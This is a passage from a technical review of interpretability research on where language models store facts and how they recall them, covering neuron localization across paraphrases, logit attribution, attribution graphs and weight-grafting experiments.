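| Inconsistent | Union | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons found for one wording also impaired the model's answers to the other wordings when the fact was consistent, but almost never when it was inconsistent. The same difference appeared in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, and with edits that replaced the old answer with a new one. This is stronger evidence than the overlap score that inconsistent facts lack a stable core of neurons that the model needs for every wording, because erasing such a core should have impaired the other answers too.

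However, for both kinds of fact, the model still answered 66–72% of the queries without the neurons that the method had found for them.

The 105% rise in perplexity is harder to interpret, because sets that overlap less have a larger union, and removing many neurons can damage a model regardless of what those neurons store. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the damage comes from the number alone.

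### Neurons that belong to queries

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, the query localization assumption. It holds that each query for a fact has its own neurons, and that attention determines which of them become active.

They tested the link between queries and neurons by suppressing and enhancing several groups of neurons while the model answered one query. The neurons found for that query affected the answer's probability most. For inconsistent facts, the neurons found for other wordings had much less effect, even when all of them were changed together. For consistent facts, the gap was smaller. The comparison favors the query's own neurons because the method selected them for their effect on that query. But the other wordings' neurons form a larger group, so their weak effect is fairly good evidence that the wording changes which neurons matter.

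To study the role of attention, Chen and colleagues defined a "knowledge synapse" as a token position, in a given head and layer, whose total attention exceeds 0.3 times the average. Suppressing attention at these positions lowered the activation of the neurons found for the query and the probability of the answer. The activation of neurons found for other wordings, and of random neurons, hardly changed.

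The experiment shows that the active neurons depend on the output of attention, which is consistent with both accounts of retrieval. It is weaker evidence that attention selects among several stores of the same fact, because the neurons for other wordings may have been nearly inactive already, leaving little to suppress. The definition of a synapse also isn't limited to attention to the subject or relation, so it could easily include attention to the first token, which attracts attention whatever it is.

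Enhancing attention changed the answer less than suppressing it did. Chen and colleagues interpret this as saturation and infer that attention selects facts but does not store them. But a head that stored the fact could also saturate, and Elhelo and Geva's experiments on capitals suggest that some heads store facts.

### An editing method that looks for stable neurons

Chen and colleagues also used their findings to choose better neurons to edit. If $\mu$ is a neuron's average score over the wordings of a fact and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the neuron's new score is

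$$CAS = 0.7\mu - 0.3\sigma$$

They edited the neurons that scored above 0.3 times the maximum. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing these neurons made the model fail on 30% of the other wordings, up from 4%, while perplexity rose by only 9%. In a test with 100 successive edits, the average score on other wordings was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for editing one wording's neurons.

They present this as support for query localization, but it arguably better supports a weaker version of the original thesis. The method finds neurons that matter across wordings, and it achieved the same 30% for inconsistent facts as ordinary erasure did for consistent ones. For many inconsistent facts, the different wordings therefore seem to share some useful neurons. Such a neuron could have a moderate score for every wording, missing the cutoff each time but still having a high average.

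The test also favors the method because the same wordings are used to choose the neurons and to evaluate the edits. It doesn't show whether the edits would carry over to a new wording.

### A different wording is not a different relation

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the relation. The storing neuron in the toy calculation responded to Beats Music and ownership together, so it should respond to any wording that expresses ownership. Both this kind of query-dependent retrieval and a fixed store therefore predict that the neurons stay the same across paraphrases. The low overlap is evidence that the neurons depend on phrasing, which is a weaker claim than that they depend on the relation.

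Testing the stronger claim requires changing the relation. Liu and colleagues did this, but they searched for neurons shared by a whole relation, not for those that hold one fact.

The neurons found for a fact depend on its wording, which fits Niu and colleagues' view that MLPs store patterns of token expression. A neuron that helps produce a place name after "in" could easily stop mattering when the prompt ends in "is".

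Some paraphrases also change whether the relation comes before or after the subject. *Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". The MLPs at the name can use the relation only in the first prompt, where it comes before the name. Different neurons for these two prompts might therefore reflect a real difference in processing, so it would help to score paraphrases with the same word order separately.

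### Noise and interchangeable neurons

Huang and colleagues tested the same expectation on GPT-J, with 1,000 CounterFact facts in five wordings each. Using Dai and colleagues' method, they found an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt. They report the overlap between pairs of wordings as 27.5% in one place and 37.3% in another, but both figures are low. The two research groups share an institute and some authors, so this is not a fully independent replication.

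The control experiment raises doubts about the method. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the answer's probability for 85.1% of prompts, but doubling those of random neurons did so for 72.3%. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of prompts, compared with 82.6% for random ones. These figures count only the direction of each change, not its size, so the located neurons may still have had larger effects. But if many of them have little to do with the fact, the low overlap between wordings is weak evidence about where the fact is stored.

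Even with a perfect method, redundancy among neurons could lower the overlap between the sets found for different wordings. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that helped the model answer two-option questions about capitals. For each question, between 15 and 306 different minimal subsets produced half of the full effect, and for eight of the ten questions some of these subsets had no neurons in common. With so many equally effective subsets, a small change in scores could make a search return a different subset.

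The same experiment shows why a drop in performance after erasing neurons is weak evidence that they store a fact. Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons apparently had to be active, but their activations didn't need to be specific to the question. *Darkness Visible* reports a similar result for the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, where copying the top 20 neurons' activations between prompts transferred none of five capitals. Both tests are small, and in the first the model only had to choose a letter.

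Analyzing individual neurons may add to the instability. *The Knowledge Microscope* reports that edits to features carry over to rephrased queries better than edits to neurons do. A fact could have a stable representation spread over many neurons, and each wording could push a different few of them over the threshold.

High overlap between the neurons found for different wordings of a fact would not prove that those neurons store it, because Dai and colleagues' method also finds some of the same neurons for different facts with the same relation. The consistency score should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the overlap between neurons found for different facts in the same wording.

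### The same fact in different task formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, varied the task as well as the wording, using formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, they trained a separate mask for each fact in each format. Each mask selected neurons and attention heads whose removal harmed the model's performance on that fact in that format, but not on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.

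They trained the masks on five wordings and tested them on two new ones. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components reduced accuracy by 29–89% in the target format and by at most 8% elsewhere. So the same components can matter for a fact in wordings the search never used. This is evidence against the strongest version of query localization, in which every paraphrase has its own neurons.

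The components for different formats were almost entirely separate, even when the masks were free to overlap. However, the training penalized any effect on other formats, so the masks would tend to exclude components that several formats share. The result shows that some of the components behind an answer are specific to a format, but the model could also have a store common to all formats. Elhelo and colleagues note that they did not determine how many alternative sets of components support each fact.

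In a second experiment, which did not use masks, Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through training and recorded when it first answered each fact correctly in each format. If the formats shared a common store of facts, then once the model knew a fact in one format and could generally handle another, it should have been able to answer correctly in both. In 47.9% of cases, it did not answer correctly in the second format by the expected point.

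Separate storage is only one explanation. Another is that picking Paris from a list may take less knowledge than recalling it. Facts that the model first knew through multiple choice or similar tasks seldom carried over to open questions, while facts it first knew through tasks that required producing the answer carried over much more often.

### Stable processing at the subject

None of this rules out enrichment at the subject. "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music belongs to" begin with the same words, so the causal mask makes the activations at "Music" identical in both prompts. A neuron there could still get a different attribution score in each prompt, because the score measures its effect on the final answer. The difference would come from how later components use the subject's vector, which is the same in both prompts.

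The token position at which the method measures neurons therefore matters, but Chen and colleagues do not state it. One open-source implementation, *knowledge neurons*, uses the last position in GPT models. Neurons there also handle the grammar of the next word, and the last word often differs between paraphrases. The model could write the same facts about Beats Music at "Music" for every wording, then use different neurons at "by" than at "to" to turn them into an answer.

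In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for stable neurons at the last-subject position. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", where the attribute comes before the subject, so the mask does not guarantee stability. For each of 200 well-known subjects, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the subjects. In the examples they tested, the search usually found the same neuron when the subject's name was misspelled, shortened to an acronym or written in another language.

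The search is designed to favor stable neurons, so the interventions are more informative. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed near 1. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

Yona and colleagues then replaced the subject's name with "X", gave "X" the average vector for a subject and activated a single neuron linked to the original subject. They used 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's top five when the name was present. The right answer returned to the top five for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each subject, which may inflate the result. The effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other six models.

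In Qwen2.5-7B at least, a stable signal for the subject can support answers to different questions, but it is less clear whether that signal contains facts or only identifies the person. The Obama neuron is in layer 2, and the model's layers are numbered 0 to 27, so the model could look up Obama's spouse in any of the 25 later layers.

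## Adding up what each component contributes to the answer

The Obama neuron's effect doesn't show which later components supply the answer. One way to find out is direct logit attribution, which splits the answer's score into parts, one for each attention head and MLP. This works because the vector used to make the prediction is a sum that includes each component's output.

### Splitting a score into parts

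The model scores a word $t$ by comparing the final position's last vector with the word's output direction $u_t$. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the terms that add up to this vector, the score (or logit) is

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot (c_1 + c_2 + \dots)}{\sigma} = \frac{u_t \cdot c_1}{\sigma} + \frac{u_t \cdot c_2}{\sigma} + \dots$$

The scaling factor $\sigma$ comes from a final normalization step. It depends on the whole sum, so the method fixes $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run.

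Suppose the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", the two candidate answers are Apple and Ford, and $\sigma$ is 1. Suppose also that each output direction has only two numbers, the first high for company names and the second high for words related to digital music. Apple's direction is then $(1, 1)$ and Ford's is $(1, 0)$.

| Component | Output | Adds to Apple | Adds to Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head reading "owned by" | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
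| Head reading "Beats Music" | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| MLP at "by" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |

A lead of 3 makes Apple about 20 times as likely as Ford, because probabilities grow exponentially with scores. Without the head that reads "Beats Music", the two would tie. The first head and the MLP supply half of Apple's score, but they add the same amount to Ford's. They do put Apple ahead of other kinds of words, such as "Streaming", which has the direction $(0, 1)$ and also scores 3. Without those two components, Apple would tie with "Streaming".

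Direct logit attribution also detects many small contributions to the same word, which Geva and colleagues' extraction events don't capture. However, it measures only what a component writes at the final position. The early MLPs at "Music" write at a different position, so their direct contribution is zero even if a later head copies "Apple" from what they wrote. The method alone therefore can't show whether the model enriches the subject.

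### Four sources of the answer

Chughtai and colleagues applied the method mainly to Pythia-2.8B, with shorter checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. They hand-wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering 10 relations. The prefix "Fact:" slightly improved the model's answers. It also keeps the subject out of the first position, where attention to it would be harder to measure. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring words, and it usually came first.

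An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so they could split each head's contribution by source. For each relation, they averaged over the prompts how much a head raised the right answer's score by reading the subject's tokens and how much by reading the relation's tokens. They classed a head as a relation head if the relation's share was more than ten times the subject's, as a subject head if the reverse was true, and as mixed otherwise.

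Subject heads raise the logits of the subject's attributes whether or not they are relevant to the question. For example, some raise the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Most specialize in one kind of attribute. Head 9 in layer 21, for example, produces "basketball" from the vector for Michael Jordan and "tennis" from the one for Roger Federer.

Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type. For example, the strongest relation head ranked England and the Netherlands above France as the country of the Eiffel Tower.

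Mixed heads use both the relation words and the subject's name. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 raised "games" by 1.08 and "basketball" by 1.03 through its attention to the relation words. Its attention to the name raised "basketball" most, by 0.40. In total, the head raised "basketball" by 1.43 and "games" by 1.35.

The direct effect of the MLPs at the final position resembles that of relation heads. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output favored Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and France was not among the top 50 words.

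The right answer ranks first because it is both an attribute of the subject and an answer that fits the relation. The model's top answers for the Eiffel Tower are consistent with this explanation. France came first, followed by Belgium, which is a country, and Paris, which is related to the tower.

### Whether relation heads ignore the subject

Relation heads could still receive information about the subject through the relation words, which can attend to the subject's name. But when Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the strongest relation heads between athletes, as described earlier, the model did no worse on average.

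In the same test for countries, the right answer's probability also did not fall on average, though its lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly. So these relation heads seem to depend little on the subject.

The independence is weaker in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. There, head 6 in layer 26 raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words. When the researchers blocked those words from attending to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. They suggest another head had first copied the athlete's sport to the word "sport". They expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits in general.

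The blocking experiment would have had the same result under query-dependent retrieval, in which only the athlete's identity moves to "sport" and an MLP there looks up the game.

Mixed heads in the smaller model show some of the same leakage. The researchers blocked every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then checked how highly each head ranked the right answer using the relation words alone. The rank got worse in 11 of 18 cases and improved in 3. The average drop was 167 places, but a single drop of 2,860 accounts for nearly all of it.

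### How much each source contributes

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the score. They also measure the right answer's score, not its lead over rival answers. As in the Apple and Ford example, an MLP that raises every country's score equally can supply much of France's score without helping the model choose France over Belgium.

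Chughtai and colleagues also removed each source's direct contribution and measured the model's loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less likely. They left indirect effects in place, so that later components would not compensate for the removal. The table shows the rise in loss for four of the relations.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
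| Sport an athlete plays | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Country of a landmark | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Company behind a product | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Main nutrient in a food | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The balance varies widely between relations. Removing the subject heads has little effect for sports, probably because the mixed heads also bring information about the athlete. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

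### What a sum can and cannot select

These results fit neither strong account well. Subject heads move both the requested attribute and irrelevant ones to the final position, and no component has to respond to the combination of subject and relation. The answer combines two parts, neither of which is a lookup of the fact: information about the subject that doesn't depend on the relation, and information about the relation that doesn't depend on the subject.

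It is unclear whether subject heads read an enriched vector or store the facts themselves. Chughtai and colleagues take the idea of enrichment from earlier work without testing it. One subject head for countries gives "Italy" for the Colosseum but "Jordan" for Michael Jordan, which looks more like a response to his surname than a stored fact.

A plain sum also fails when two of a subject's attributes fit the relation, as with Ana's two cities in Nichani and colleagues' model without an MLP. The handwritten prompts mostly avoid this problem, since an athlete usually has one sport, one league and one country. But a model could not work out which of his clubs Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 just by adding his attributes to a list of football clubs.

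Niwa and colleagues studied facts of this kind in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts begin with a year, which affects the answer by two routes whose contributions add up. The first route goes through the subject. When they copied the subject's vector from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's less likely, while answers for other years changed little. In the second route, the final position attends directly to the year, and MLPs in the upper layers use this signal to favor the right answer over others of the same type.

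The relation also changed which heads attended to the subject, far more than the year did. To test whether this affects the answer, Niwa and colleagues identified the most relation-sensitive heads on one set of facts, then removed what those heads carried from the subject to the final position on other facts. They conclude that the heads causally support the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a handful of subject heads whose attention clearly followed the question, all of them concerned with countries. In the newer models, the relation seems to play a larger part in selecting the answer through attention, as in the three-stage picture. The difference could also come from the facts tested, since selection matters more when several answers compete.

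### Tracing the sum back to the prompt

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step, from a component to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also add up contributions at earlier steps. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the MLPs that is built from features. Each feature is active on only a small share of tokens and often has a recognizable meaning, such as "basketball".

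For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their actual values. The input to a feature $t$ is then a sum over earlier features $s$, as a word's score is a sum over components:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. The sum also includes terms for the prompt's words and for errors, which are the parts of the MLP outputs that the features don't reproduce. An attribution graph shows the most influential features and connections as nodes and arrows.

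One of their examples is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which an 18-layer research model completes with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths:

- "Plays" and "sport" activate features for naming a sport, which raise basketball, football and other sports.
- "Michael Jordan" activates features related to basketball, which raise "basketball" and lower "football".

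Some features also raise "basketball" through attention heads alone. Among the subject features, one in layer 1 already detects the pair "Michael Jordan", but many others contribute, including features for other celebrities.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of a whole group of features. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. This supports the claim of two parallel paths. But the experiment held attention fixed, so the relation could not change which heads attended to the name, which is one of the main ways the paths could interact.

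### Factual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They again found one path specific to basketball and another for naming a sport, and reported several parallel paths for nearly every prompt they examined.

The relation in a prompt can lead a model to an answer even when the model has no stored facts about the subject. Given an unfamiliar name in the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model answered "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model said it could not find a record of him. In chats, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model named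 a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The model's processing of the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is closer to a lookup. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

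The "Austin" features receive input from both the state and the relation, as query-dependent retrieval requires. They could work like the storing neuron in the earlier toy calculation, which stayed inactive unless both inputs were present. They could also respond partly to Texas alone and become more active when the question asks for a capital. The swap to California would succeed in either case. Activating the "Texas" features in a prompt that doesn't mention capitals would help distinguish these possibilities.

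### What the graphs leave unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much their graphs left unexplained on passages of ordinary text. With the largest set of features for the 18-layer model, 10 million, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning that about 20% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, came from error terms. A stricter score is based on tracing the influence on the output back to its sources. About 61% of that influence came from the words of the prompt and 39% from error terms.

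These figures are for full graphs. Researchers usually remove the less influential nodes to make a graph readable, which loses about another 20% of the explained behavior, and the simplified diagrams omit even more. When the features replaced the MLPs entirely, with no error terms to correct them, the most likely next word matched the original model's in only half of the test cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successful cases.

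The error scores also leave out attention. The method takes each head's attention weights as given and does not explain why a head attends to "Jordan". A graph can therefore show basketball information moving from the name to the answer without showing whether the question caused the head to retrieve it.

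## Transplanting weights from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text, gives researchers two versions of the same model: one that lacks a new fact and one that has learned it. Nief and colleagues combine the weights of the two versions to find out where the fact enters the computation. (They have revised and renamed their paper since 2025, when one version had the title *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*.)

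### Adding information or passing it on

Suppose a model learns in fine-tuning that the actor Sarah Alexander made a film with Annette O'Toole. Let $x_{\text{pre}}$ and $x_{\text{ft}}$ be the vectors that enter some layer in the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and let $f$ be what the layer adds. Activation patching takes the fine-tuned model's vector after this layer,

$$x_{\text{ft}} + f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{ft}})$$

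and writes it into the pretrained model. If the pretrained model then answers "Annette", the layer may have supplied the name. But an earlier layer may already have written it into $x_{\text{ft}}$, and then the patch would work even if this layer added nothing. Copying only the layer's output, $f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{ft}})$, doesn't solve the problem. The layer may just amplify a name that was already in its input, like the amplifying neuron in the earlier toy calculation.

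Ablation is ambiguous in the same way. In a write-up of the work, Nief adds that replacing a vector at the final position in an early layer can overwrite information that determines what attention retrieves, while replacing one in a late layer can overwrite what attention has already retrieved.

Dynamic weight grafting instead runs the fine-tuned layer on the pretrained model's own vector:

$$x_{\text{pre}} + f_{\text{ft}}(x_{\text{pre}})$$

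This does not overwrite any earlier computation, and $x_{\text{pre}}$ cannot contain the new fact. If the co-star's name now appears, the fine-tuned weights must have supplied it, because a neuron that only amplifies the name would need it to be present in $x_{\text{pre}}$ already.

A failed graft is less informative than a successful one because fine-tuning may have changed how earlier layers encode the information they pass on. A grafted layer could hold the fact and still not respond to the pretrained model's vector.

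### Choosing the weights for each token

Earlier grafting methods mixed two models once and used the mixture for the whole text. Nief and colleagues make the choice separately for each component $c$ and token position $t$:

$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The grafted model processes the prompt one token at a time and stores the vectors that later positions use in attention. If it processes an actor's name with fine-tuned weights and the final token with pretrained ones, attention at the final token uses the vectors that the fine-tuned weights computed at the name.

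Nief and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT2-XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3 1B. They created three datasets of 1,000 film records each: invented films with real actors, invented films with invented actors, and real films with their actors shuffled. Each record lists two actors and details such as the film's title, genre and setting. Each record was presented in ten differently worded texts: five in the style of articles and five shorter ones, some of which were questions with answers. This produced just under 10,000 training examples per dataset.

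The main test prompt has the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the model has to name the co-star. An answer counts as correct if the right token is among the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers chose this lenient standard because a model can reasonably continue with "the" or a film title, and because the tokenizer can split a name like "Robert" in several ways. The pattern was the same under stricter standards, but grafts at a single position did worse.

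### Enrichment, recall or both

Nief and colleagues first swapped all the weights at chosen positions. They call the route through the actor's name *enrichment* and the route through the final token *recall*. The table gives top-five accuracy for the main prompt, with invented films and real actors.

| Positions that use fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| The name and the final token | Full or nearly full accuracy in all four models |
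| Everything except those two | Near zero in all four models |
| The name only | 28% in GPT2-XL, where this route was strongest |
| The final token only | 53% in Gemma; stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT2-XL and Pythia |
| Everything except the name | Better than the final token only, except in Gemma |
| Everything except the final token | Near zero, except in GPT2-XL |

For comparison, Gemma scored 100% with fine-tuned weights throughout. The first two rows show that using them on only the name and the final token is nearly sufficient, and that the model needs them on at least one of the two.

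The 28% for the name alone is good evidence of relation-agnostic enrichment. The weights at the final token are from before the model learned the fact, so they can only pick up a co-star that the name's position already supplies. The name also comes first in this prompt, so the causal mask prevents the relation from influencing the computation at that position.

The 53% for the final token alone is equally good evidence of the other route. Here the pretrained weights process the name, so its vector can identify the actor but cannot contain the new co-star, and the model has to retrieve the co-star at the final position. The weak forms of the two accounts allow this kind of redundancy, but the strong forms exclude it.

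However, the evidence that either route can work alone is uneven. On this prompt, three of the four models gave almost no correct answers when the final token kept its pretrained weights and all the other tokens, including the name, had fine-tuned ones. Enrichment may still have occurred in those models, but in a form that the pretrained weights at the final token could not use. In Gemma, adding fine-tuned weights at the name raised accuracy from 53% to nearly 100%. Those weights may have written the co-star into the name's vector, or only made the actor easier to identify at the final token.

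The words between the name and the final token also matter, especially in GPT2-XL and Pythia. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model can extract the co-star from an enriched name at these words and pass it to the final token. But in a test where the name was not enriched, using fine-tuned weights on every word after the name worked much better than using them on the last word alone, so some of the lookup, or some preparation for it, apparently also happens at these words.

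### Where the labels are less clear

An attention head's linear map consists of a value matrix, which the model applies at the position being attended to, and an output matrix, which it applies at the position attending to it. Position grafting therefore groups a head's value matrix with the name and its output matrix with the final token. If a late head's fine-tuned value matrix turns a label for Sarah Alexander into "Annette O'Toole", this counts as enrichment, even if no MLP wrote the co-star into the name's vector. The same conversion counts as recall if the output matrix performs it. The heads that were hard to assign to either account in the first section are just as hard to assign here.

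Recall at the final token also might not depend on the relation. The tests only cover co-stars, so the weights there might respond to the actor alone. The training articles also give each film's genre and setting, so one could ask the same grafted model about those and check whether its answer changes to fit the question.

In the main prompt, the last word, "with", is part of the relation. To test whether the word or its position matters, Nief and colleagues used a second prompt, "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named". Its last word has no special connection to the relation, but the results were similar, so the position seems to matter rather than the word. But the second prompt puts the relation before the name, so a successful graft at the name no longer shows that enrichment is relation-agnostic.

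The results were similar on the other two datasets, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on whether the model already knew the actors or on whether the new facts replaced old ones.

### Which weights perform the recall

To narrow down the recall route, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models. A model trained only on sentences that name Tom Cruise before his co-star Josh Hartnett generally can't complete "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with".

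They trained a *task model* on one order of each pair of actors and a *relation model* on both orders, then tested the order that only the relation model had learned. Both models have learned the sentence patterns, so the main difference between them should be the fact in the tested order.

They then ran the task model with selected weights from the relation model at the final token. In Gemma and Llama, transplanting only the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as transplanting all the attention and MLP weights. Doing this in just the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. Transplanting the MLPs without the output matrices lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama, according to Nief.

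Nief and colleagues infer that the output matrices learn to trigger the right recall in the late MLPs. But an output matrix also writes directly to the residual stream, so it could supply part of the answer itself, as the heads for capitals in Elhelo and Geva's experiments seem to do. Grafting shows that the new information enters through these weights, but it doesn't show whether they only trigger recall or also store part of the answer.

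In another experiment, the researchers combined three models. They started with the pretrained model and, at the final token in the second half of the layers, used the task model's attention with the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. They then tried transplanting various components of the task model at the name, and concluded that recall needs task-trained attention at both the name and the final token.

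This does not fit well with the 53% that Gemma reached with pretrained weights at the name. A mixture of three models may be more fragile. The task model was also trained on both actors together in the other order, so its attention weights may hold some trace of the association.

### The difference from the attention knockout results

Late MLPs play a larger role in the component results than in Geva and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J, where attention mattered more for extracting the answer. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods. Blocking attention keeps the subject's information from reaching later MLPs, so it does great damage even if one of them holds the fact. Grafting lets that information through and changes only what the model does with it.

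The choice of models may matter as much. Nief and colleagues traced recall to the output matrices and MLPs in Gemma and Llama, but recall was much weaker in GPT2-XL, one of the two models Geva and colleagues studied. Both findings could be correct for the models they came from.

It is unclear why recall is stronger in the newer models. Nief and colleagues suspect that these have more expressive attention, and that GPT2-XL's many layers favor enrichment. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and Pythia 32, compared with 18 in Gemma and 16 in Llama, so a name gets more processing in the older models. The older models also differ from the newer ones in MLP design and training data. Position encoding is a less likely cause, because Pythia uses the same type as Gemma and Llama. Four models are too few to separate the remaining explanations.

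### Facts from Wikipedia articles

Template sentences are much more uniform than ordinary text, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five machine-written rephrasings of each. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the name and the final token again restored nearly all the accuracy. Using them at all the other tokens instead gave no better accuracy than the pretrained model.

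Each route alone recovered some accuracy, but less than it did with the templates, so the researchers also reported whether the answer was among the top 50 tokens. The test is small, and its results may depend on the order in which an article mentions people. Gemma may also have seen information about some of the films before their release. Still, the same two positions mattered in more natural text, so it is less likely that the templates created the whole pattern.

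### How training text affects what a name reveals

The training text is one influence on which route a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, one each for the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work.

After this training, they fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, and the sentences always in the same order, the model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model and more passes over the data didn't solve the problem. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and sentence orders, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

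To explain the gap, they trained nearly linear probes on the last layer's vector at the tokens just before each attribute. The earliest of these tokens is "on" in "Anya Briar Forger was born on". The table shows how often a probe at that token could identify the first token of attributes that appear later in the fixed-order biographies.

| Biographies in training | Birth city | University | Employer | Test questions answered |
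|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | 5.9% | 38.0% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 44.6% | 44.0% | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| Baseline: most common value | 2.5% | 37.0% | 1.5% | – |

With one biography per person, the employer became readable only just before the model had to write it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came earlier, as in "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". This is query-dependent retrieval, but the query is most of a biography, so a question that contains only the name and the relation doesn't match it. The exception was the birth date, which always came right after the name. The model correctly answered 33% of the questions about it.

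When the biographies were varied, the probe could read nearly every attribute at the first point, regardless of which one the sentence was about to mention. Relation-agnostic enrichment predicts this. But the probe reads the vector a few words after the name, so it doesn't show that the model wrote all the attributes at the name itself.

The order of the sentences seems to matter more than their wording. Accuracy on questions was 70% with five orders of the same six sentences and 41% with five wordings in a fixed order. With five wordings in a fixed order, repeating the full name in every sentence raised the probe's accuracy for the employer from 5.5% to 98.1%. Reordering the sentences and repeating the name both often put the name closer to an attribute, with fewer other facts in between, which makes the name a more useful cue.

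When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose significantly for people with a single biography. If real models behave the same way, they may encode attributes in the names of obscure subjects partly because of how they learned about famous subjects.

Nief and colleagues modeled their training data on this work and worded each fact in several ways, so their design may have encouraged enrichment. Neither group grafted weights from models trained on varied and unvaried text. That experiment would show whether variety moves a fact from one route to the other or improves both.

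### Mixing facts and questions

Training on questions and biographies together can also help. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions, then connected them with the biographies, and only later could answer questions about the other half.

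Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues tested this on ordinary pretrained models in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B on one fixed-order biography for each of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of those people. In two-stage training, the model saw the biographies before the questions, while in mixed training it saw both together. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers about the other half of the people.

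| | Two-stage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
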